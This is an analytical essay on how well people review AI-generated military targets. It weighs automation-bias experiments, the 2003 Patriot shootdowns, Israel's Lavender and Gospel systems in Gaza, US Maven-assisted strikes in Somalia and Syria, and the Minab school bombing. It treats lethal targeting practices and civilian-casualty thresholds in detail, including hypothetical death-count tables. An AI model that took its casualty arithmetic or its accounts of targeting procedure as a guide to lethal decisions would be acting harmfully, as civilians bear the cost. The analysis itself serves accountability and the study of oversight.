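Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with partly or wholly hidden features. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own. They described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

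Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent for those with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may not yet know where it fails.

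The curve counts switches to both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure errors. Participants also found the task very hard. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and it may be sensible for people that unsure to take advice. People with a perfect practice score switched after 18 percent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got every practice round wrong.

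In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main test used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against features they could see. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group. The margins of error are wide (roughly 4 to 12 percent for the cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the comparison group), but they don't overlap.

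These percentages leave out participants who misidentified the aircraft and then heard the AI agree, so they understate how often people ended up wrong. Cadets took into account how well the adviser had been tested, as a reviewer should. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

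Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets answered three years after the public did, by which time AI tools had become far more common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been keener. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, although the researchers adjusted for this.

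Participants deferred to the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

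| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants still followed random advice in most cases, and online they did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text, and in 67.9 percent with a humanoid that had a face and gestures. A plain label on a targeting screen could therefore be quite persuasive.

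The symbol was gone and nobody told people how often they or the robot had been right, so they had little to go on except a fading memory. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, and those who held firm at about 66. The experiment in effect tested reviewers who had no independent information. The West Point study let people check the features of the aircraft, and far fewer followed wrong advice. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect this gap if being able to check matters a great deal.

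*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found more resistance. Participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people who follow advice blindly may not notice or admit it. One participant called the AI "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. An officer with that attitude might question a machine's advice on whether a strike is justified but still accept its identification of a truck as a launcher.

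### From volunteers to trained cells

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of ordinary adults by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. Later results from West Point suggest they do differ, so the figures for the public probably overstate how often trained targeteers would accept wrong advice on a similar task. Targeteers also have colleagues and reference files to consult, and can sometimes send a drone for another look.

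Other differences suggest that real cells could do worse. In all the identification experiments, people made up their own minds before they heard the advice. A user of MSS sees a box already drawn around an object and may never form a separate opinion. The advice in the experiments was also wrong much more often than a usable targeting system would be, so participants had more reason to stay alert. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too short to show what happens late in a night shift.

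The studies also tested only whether people accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't measure omissions, such as failing to act because the software raised no alert.

For these reasons, it would be a mistake to use 8.3 percent, or any of the other figures, in the formula for wrong targets approved. The experiments are better evidence of what helps people resist bad advice, such as skill at the task and a way to check the advice, than of how many errors a targeting cell will miss.

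### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, counted 11 engagements, including these two.

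The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defense. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister reporting to Parliament on the official inquiry, said that no single cause was to blame. One factor was that the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. According to FlightGlobal (2004), it had appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The battery was also operating on its own because of a communications equipment problem.

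The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have classified the Tornado differently as its flight path changed. Accounts differ on how much the crew decided, but either way they could have stopped the launch and did not. The British inquiry describes a crew choosing whether to engage, while Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and would fire unless someone overrode them.

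Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

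The tactical director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training, used less experienced people, and taught them to follow drills and trust the system without question. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode.

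Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Staying alert all day for a rare event and then judging it correctly in seconds is hard. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes the main human failing as a loss of "effective control". Effective control requires operators, not the automated system, to make the final decision to shoot. Hawley adds that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the console.

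Independent information could have helped. Philip Coyle, a former chief Pentagon weapons inspector, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to fly over them. But the Tornado's crew died after a series of failures in equipment, communications, training and rules, and two incidents are too few to show which failure mattered most.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule made mistaken shots unlikely but also prevented most correct ones. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but about ten years after the shootdowns the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still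 judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

Patriot crews worked under harsher conditions than most targeting cells. They had a minute to decide and believed a missile might be coming at them. In automatic mode, the system fired unless the crew stopped it, whereas an officer using MSS has to approve a strike. A cell chasing a launcher that is about to fire faces conditions much closer to those of the Patriot crews than a cell reviewing a factory for tomorrow's strikes.

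### Speed without loss of rigor

CSIS are more hopeful about what human reviewers can do with MSS. They argue that the software adds speed without loss of rigor because people still check the labels, and because analysts can concentrate on what matters once it has done the first round of searching and counting. This is plausible, and the West Point results suggest that trained people can reject many wrong labels. But CSIS give no error rates from before or after MSS was introduced, and they rely partly on unpublished Palantir documents. They also write that the software makes checking labels "quick and straightforward", which helps when the labels are clear, but an unclear image may need slow work.

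A better argument for the software is that it removes errors that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Suppose that under the old methods a record passes through eight manual transfers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of introducing a serious mistake, such as a wrong digit in a coordinate. The chance that it arrives with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9 percent. A direct link between the systems would prevent all of these mistakes, including some that no reviewer could catch because they happen after approval.

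On these invented figures, if the cell's reviewers went from catching 60 of 100 wrong nominations to catching 20, they would miss 40 more errors, about as many as the software would prevent. The real balance could be far better or far worse. Officers would have caught some of the copying errors anyway, and others would have been harmless. A shared record also removes duplicate copies, whose disagreements sometimes alerted someone to a mistake.

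Fewer hand-overs may prevent other kinds of accidents. Kometer argues that spreading the work of an air strike across many people could make accidents more likely, because they drift from procedures in quiet periods and then fail to work together when events speed up. The F-18 shootdown fits this argument well. The person who gave the order and the batteries that received it were in different places, and a shared display showing each battery's mode might have saved the pilot.

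Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the old system also made deadly mistakes despite large staffs and rigorous processes, including the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A small cell could therefore be an improvement even if it makes errors. They also forecast that similar software for other military tasks could preserve quality and human judgment.

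Researchers could settle the matter with a fair exercise that compares MSS with the older tools at several speeds. At each speed, they would measure the share of wrong nominations that reviewers approve and the share of right ones. If reviewers catch the same share of errors at 80 nominations an hour as at 30, CSIS is right about rigor. If the approval rates for right and wrong nominations move closer together as the pace rises, review is becoming a formality. The researchers should also record where each error came from, because a large drop in copying mistakes could hide a rise in misidentified targets in the total error count.

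A fairly small exercise could detect a large drop in the share of errors that reviewers catch. With about 20 wrong nominations at each speed, researchers could usually tell a reviewer who catches 60 percent from one who catches 20 percent. To tell 60 percent from 50, they would need nearly 400 at each speed. Wartime records are much harder to use. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, finding 20 errors means establishing what was really at about 2,000 places, including those nobody struck.

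## Human review in Israel's targeting in Gaza

The most detailed public account of people reviewing targets nominated by a machine during a war comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli online magazine, and its Hebrew sister outlet Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former intelligence personnel and described a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six officers and described another system. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central allegations.

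### What the systems produced

The Gospel suggests buildings and other sites as targets. According to the IDF (2024), it combines separate datasets and picks out objects that may be linked to an armed group, so that an analyst can concentrate on them. The officers said it suggested the homes of suspected junior militants, among other targets, and that the file on each home gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

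The military first used the Gospel in action in 2021. WYSU's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, cites a review of the 2021 campaign by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which found that the military had not kept a record of the targets its analysts rejected. The model's training data therefore included many real targets but few of the things that people mistake for them. Blaise Misztal of the institute hoped that the military had since corrected this.

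According to the officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to identify features they shared. It then scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, doesn't name Lavender but gives examples of features that could raise such a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a potential target. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered their family home.

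The officers said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. +972's earlier report put Israel's estimate of Hamas membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If both numbers are right, at least 7,000 of the people marked belonged to another group, such as Islamic Jihad, or were not militants at all. Neither number is firm, and the number marked changed whenever someone moved the threshold.

### More targets from a larger staff

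Three comparisons of the old and new methods are in circulation, and they differ widely.

| Speaker | Old method | New method | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv Kochavi, former IDF chief of staff, in a 2023 interview | At times 50 targets a year in Gaza | 100 a day in 2021 | 730 times |
| Kochavi, at a military intelligence conference | A year's targets | The same number in a month or two | 6 to 12 times |
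| Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the government | 50 to 100 in 300 days, from 20 officers | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |

Kochavi's larger ratio compares a year when few targets were produced with days of war. His smaller ratio, reported by JNS, covers several fronts and is probably closer to the usual gain. Mimran's figures are his own estimate.

Kochavi's 100 targets a day seem to be the output of a large staff and its software together, though The Jewish Press (2024) credits them to an AI system. In the interview, as +972 quotes it, he was describing the military's targeting directorate, "a unit that includes hundreds of officers and soldiers", which he then called a machine that processes data "with the help of AI". NPR's numbers for 2021 support this reading. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in 11 days, of which about 200 came from the Gospel.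 Kochavi said that the military attacked half of the 100 new daily targets, which would make 550 over the same period, more than the 200 from the Gospel.

Mimran gives a headcount only for the old method, in which 20 officers worked for 300 days. That is 6,000 officer-days, or 60 to 120 for each target. If 300 people worked with the software for the 10 to 12 days, each of the 200 targets took 15 to 18 person-days. The organization would then be 50 to 120 times as fast, but each person only about three to eight times as productive. The gain per person could be larger, because the directorate also works on other fronts and fewer than 300 people may have worked on these targets.

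None of these accounts describes a cut in staff. The military created the directorate in 2019 and called up reservists after 7 October, including one of +972's main sources, who worked in a target operations room. The staff stayed the same size or grew, output rose, and the labor spent on each target fell. By contrast, a small cell in the 18th Airborne Corps is said to have matched a large one.

The wartime production figures are imprecise. About four weeks into the war, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate produced some 150 targets a day and had tripled its list to over 12,000. Tripling the list would require adding about 8,000 targets, which would take about 53 days at that rate.

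The totals for targets struck, which +972 compiled mostly from official statements, show more clearly what changed:

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck targets more slowly in 2021, with the Gospel, than in 2012 without it. The supply of targets limited strikes only after a campaign had gone on for some time. Officers told +972 that the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the prepared list ran down again, and the military used the Gospel to generate hundreds of new targets, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized by Ynetnews. The Gospel's clearest effect may have been to let a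 very fast campaign continue.

### Twenty seconds to check for a man

The officers said that in earlier wars, marking one person for killing took a long time because intelligence staff had to establish that he was a senior militant, find his home and know when he was in it. They could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, commanders made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of people.

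About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged 90 percent of the results correct. According to the officers, the army then approved general use of the lists and no longer required anyone to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked a person. For suspected junior militants, an officer only had to confirm that the target was a man, and could do so by listening to a voice. This check assumed that the military wings had no women.

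A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human". Several officers described checking that the target was a man, but only B. gave the 20-second figure. It covers only identification, and he said an examination of expected civilian harm still followed.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the checks were so short, since 100 checks of 20 seconds each take only 33 minutes. B. may have had other duties that filled his shift, but by his account the procedure required no further checking.

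The check could catch few errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 15 of those 100 are women. The officer removes the women, leaving 85 errors among 985 names, or 8.6 percent. Men marked wrongly pass as easily as men marked correctly, so for men the review is nominal in the strict sense. B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A male voice on the line would seem to confirm such a mistake. Of the four conditions for a real review, independent information was most plainly missing.

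The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. A sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A larger problem is what the staff counted as correct. +972 writes in one place that they tested for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 percent were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct, the share who were not militants was higher than 10 percent.

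The error rate would also have changed with the threshold, so a test at one threshold is little evidence of the rate at a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software flagged civil defense workers and police.

Some officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment, while a model applies the same rule every time. But showing that the machine made fewer mistakes would require comparing it with human analysts on the same cases, and no such test has appeared. Another officer argued that a junior militant wasn't worth the time needed to investigate him. He was arguing for accepting errors, and so for placing investigators' time above the life of a man who may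 have been marked by mistake.

### The military's account of the analyst's duties

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. Its fuller statement of June 2024, which it has since updated, sets out the procedure:

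1. A trained and authorized analyst examines the basis for a suggestion from the software, along with any other relevant sources, and decides whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target.
2. An authorized intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding.
3. Other professionals add operational, legal and humanitarian assessments.
4. A commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage against civilian harm for that particular strike.

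The IDF says the software can't be the sole basis for identifying a target and makes analysis more accurate. Lawyers from the military's International Law Department also review proposed targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting*, an account by visiting specialists in the law of war. The visitors had no inside information about how the IDF was carrying out its strikes in the new war.

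Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the accounts given by the IDF and by officers partly agree. In both, software is used for a first pass through the data, but they differ on whether serious analysis follows. Officers under pressure can skip thorough research even when a standing procedure requires it. If that were the only difference, the IDF's description of its rules and the officers' description of their work could both be true.

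The accounts conflict on two points. The officers say that the army authorized them to act on Lavender's lists without further research, while the IDF says that its rules forbid this. The officers also describe fixed numbers of permitted civilian deaths for whole classes of target, and one of them said that the International Law Department had given this "sweeping approval". The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually, never by category.

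The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI center in the Israeli military's Unit 8200, introduced as "Col. Yoav". He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the system had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. +972 obtained a recording of the talk. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but it predicted whether a person was a militant, and the IDF later denied making such predictions. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

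Outside support for the officers' accounts is uneven. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? were widely used over two years of war. That strengthens the evidence that the tools mattered, but doesn't confirm how long anyone spent reviewing a name. A research overview published by IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, describes both systems as aids to building target profiles, but relies on the investigative reports for this description. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

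### What commanders permitted

Even perfect review of every name would have left many families in danger because, according to the officers, commanders had agreed in advance to kill civilians along with the target. One officer said the early limit was 15 civilians for each junior militant, and another said it was 20. When the target was a senior commander, the limit sometimes exceeded 100. A security official said that in previous operations, a strike on a home expected to kill up to five civilians could be approved only if a senior commander lived there, and even then it was not always approved.

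The table compares the effects of review and of the limit in a simple hypothetical case where 1,000 men are marked, 100 of them wrongly, and each is in a separate house with as many civilians as the limit allows. It shows how many civilians would die, including the wrongly marked men.

| Review | Limit of 15 civilians | Limit of 5 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Catches no errors | 15,100 | 5,100 |
| Catches every error | 13,500 | 4,500 |

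These are upper limits, not estimates of deaths, since many houses would have held fewer people. On these numbers, perfect review lowers the total by 11 percent, while reducing the limit from 15 to five lowers it by 66 percent. The lower limit would also reduce the number of strikes. B. said this happened when commanders cut the limit to five after the first week, and that officers found it hard to attack because they could not bomb a house while a whole family was at home. Commanders then raised the limit again.

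The timing also points to policy. In the first five days of the war, the IDF struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. It had struck nine power targets in the whole 2021 campaign. This increase came more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The Gospel may have suggested some of the buildings, but commanders chose to attack so many of that kind. The IDF said the buildings contained Hamas facilities, while intelligence sources said the main aim was to put pressure on civilians.

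Other strikes did not require a list of names. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on interviews with 15 intelligence and security officers, reports that the army bombed residential areas when it didn't know exactly where Hamas commanders were hiding underground. Checking the commanders' identities more carefully would not have protected the residents, because the army already knew whom it was targeting but not exactly where they were.

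Pressure to produce more targets also affected the software. A member of the targeting directorate said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. B. recalled people shouting for more. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In each case, people decided to accept weaker evidence or widen the search, and the software applied that decision on a large scale.

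But policy doesn't explain everything. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track junior militants, so an order to kill all of them would have had little effect without a quick way to produce names and addresses. Software was also used to estimate civilian harm. +972 reports that the automated count of civilians in each house was inaccurate, and a limit of five or 15 civilians offers little protection if the count is wrong. It also reports that officers sometimes bombed a home after the target had left because nobody had checked again.

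The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. They cited American pressure, the need to save bombs, and the destruction of so many houses that the address data had lost much of its value. None of them said that the army had withdrawn Lavender or improved the review.

### What only records could settle

The list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but nobody outside the military knows how many of those people it attacked. An officer called C. spoke of 36,000 more targets waiting after a strike failed to go ahead, which suggests that the military had attacked far fewer than 37,000 at that point. Multiplying 37,000 by an error rate of 10 percent gives 3,700, which is therefore not a count of people killed by mistake.

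The officers also disagree about dates. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Others put the general approval of Lavender's lists at about the end of the second week and Lavender's widest use several weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, commanders permitted most of these strikes before the relaxed check came into force, but if the others are right, the check may have applied to thousands of decisions.

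Strike orders and decision logs could resolve this. A log of when an analyst opened a file, which sources the analyst viewed and when a second officer approved the finding would test both B.'s figure of 20 seconds and the IDF's stated procedure. The number of refusals and the reasons for them would show whether reviewers ever rejected the software's results on grounds other than the target's sex. A history of the threshold would show whether the 90 percent test still applied to people attacked later. The IDF's published replies give none of this information, although its staff reportedly tested several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and could have tested the reviewers in the same way.

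Even complete logs wouldn't settle who counts as a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the system's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If Lavender marked such an employee, an auditor who accepted the military's broader definition would record the marking as correct, but the source would consider it an error.

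## Human review in US strikes from Somalia to Iran

American officers have said much less in public about how they check AI-assisted targets than the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. The US evidence consists of casualty counts from Somalia, an account of one attack in Syria, and what officials have revealed of an unpublished inquiry into the bombing of an Iranian school. In Somalia and Syria, AI software marked objects in drone video. In the later Iran strikes, MSS handled whole target records, at least one of which was years out of date.

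### Somalia before and after Maven's arrival

Project Maven's image-recognition models reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, takes the date from Katrina Manson's book. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

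Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
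| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

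The higher rate may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. The figures show that more civilians died, but they are weak evidence that the average strike became more dangerous.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could usually target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the country's main insurgent group, only if they threatened the United States. The new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between the military and intelligence agencies. It also relaxed the requirement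 of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. These changes would have allowed more and riskier strikes even without new software.

The new rules came about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes old rules and new. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began before Maven. A better analysis would split the strikes into three periods: old rules without Maven, new rules without Maven, and new rules with Maven. Comparing the last two would remove the effect of the directive, but the middle period is very short. If one in seven of its roughly 34 strikes harmed civilians, it would contain only about five such strikes.

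Even a three-way split wouldn't show which strikes involved the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and The Intercept concluded that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample was "nigh impossible". Some of the 153 strikes may not have involved Maven, because analysts in Somalia soon stopped using its first algorithms.

The casualty counts are uncertain too. Horn Diplomat reported on a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which were "US supported", so it is easy to attribute a strike to the wrong country. Airwars' *Somalia* lists 45 US air and drone strikes in 2018 and between 2 and 11 civilian deaths from them. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 79 over two years unless the later research found many more cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties in more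 than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars thought at the time that the true number of deaths could be up to 6,800 percent higher, or nearly 140.

Manson told Democracy Now! that in one early case Microsoft, then a supplier of Maven's algorithms, found it too hard to separate men, women and children and settled for two labels, people and vehicles. An object could be as small as three pixels. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms could not. A reviewer who confirmed the label "person" would nearly always have been right, but would not have learned whether the person was a fighter. Finding that out required other intelligence, or someone who watched the person for long enough.

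Airwars says it found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they would also be consistent with Maven reducing harm slightly while looser rules increased it a great deal.

### The attack on a vehicle in Barisha

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm laborer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi relays it, Maven detected the men's vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in a helicopter attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

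The software correctly labeled the vehicle as a vehicle, so a reviewer checking the label would have found nothing to correct. The commander needed to know who was in it. An observer who had followed it from the olive press would have seen three men finish work and stop to buy coffee on the road. Nobody seems to have had that history, since the observers hadn't noticed the vehicle.

In this case, recognition software helped a small team see more but did not help it learn who was in the vehicle. The detection first appeared 300 meters from a raid in progress, which left very little time to find out. The commander had soldiers on the ground and could not rule out that the vehicle carried fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. If it had, the detection might have saved American lives. As it was, the three men might have driven past unnoticed without the software.

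The published account leaves out how long the commander took, whether anyone else studied the video, and whether the commander knew that software had found the vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's reported role became public only in 2026, so for years Barakat and the reporters who took up his case had no reason to ask about it.

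### The deaths at the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The school stood near an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the military compound. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The article appears to be the same Bloomberg investigation that most later reports cite, so those reports do not independently confirm it.

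The death toll is still disputed. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, but Reuters could not confirm the figure (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. But Pigman reported that Iran said 168 children had died, so the same number has been given both as the total and as the number of children.

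The only itemized count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in early April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It lists 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

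Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who pointed out that every figure came from Iranian government sources. She also asked why people in the area spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the early descriptions of a girls' school may have been wrong. One reason to prefer the total of 156 is that an Iranian official had little motive to publish a number below the one his government was already using. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

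### How the outdated record became a target

US intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier, and the primary military intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. Before the war, staff at US Central Command were looking for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. They entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. It is unclear from the officials' account whether a person or the software recommended it.

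The school was easy to identify by then. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times found that builders had apparently finished the separating walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Stewart and Ali also found archived copies of the school's own website.

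Nobody has disclosed when an analyst last checked the database record. Anyone who compared it carefully with an image taken after 2017 should have noticed the problem. At least one analyst noticed the changes, in 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the database, so the correction never reached it.

Officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't explain where this expectation came from. A reviewer who believes the software flags old data will assume that data without a warning are current. That would be a different mistake from accepting a wrong recommendation, which is what the experiments on automation bias tested.

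Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract says. Both sides could be right, since the software may have worked as specified while its users trusted it to do something else.

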